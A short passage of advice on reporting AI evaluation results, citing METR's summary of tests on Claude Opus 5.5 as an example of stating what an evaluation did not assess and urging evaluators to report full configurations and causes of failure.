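The line on what the evaluator did not assess is easy to omit, but it prevents many misreadings. METR (2026) includes such a line in its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5. METR names two claims about whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, and adds that the tests weren't meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's risk thresholds or assess the model's alignment.

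Few evaluators will have the budget to fill in every line for every benchmark, so they should prioritize reporting the full configuration and the causes of failure. Someone who knows both can often work out what to try next, but a zero reported with neither is very hard to interpret.
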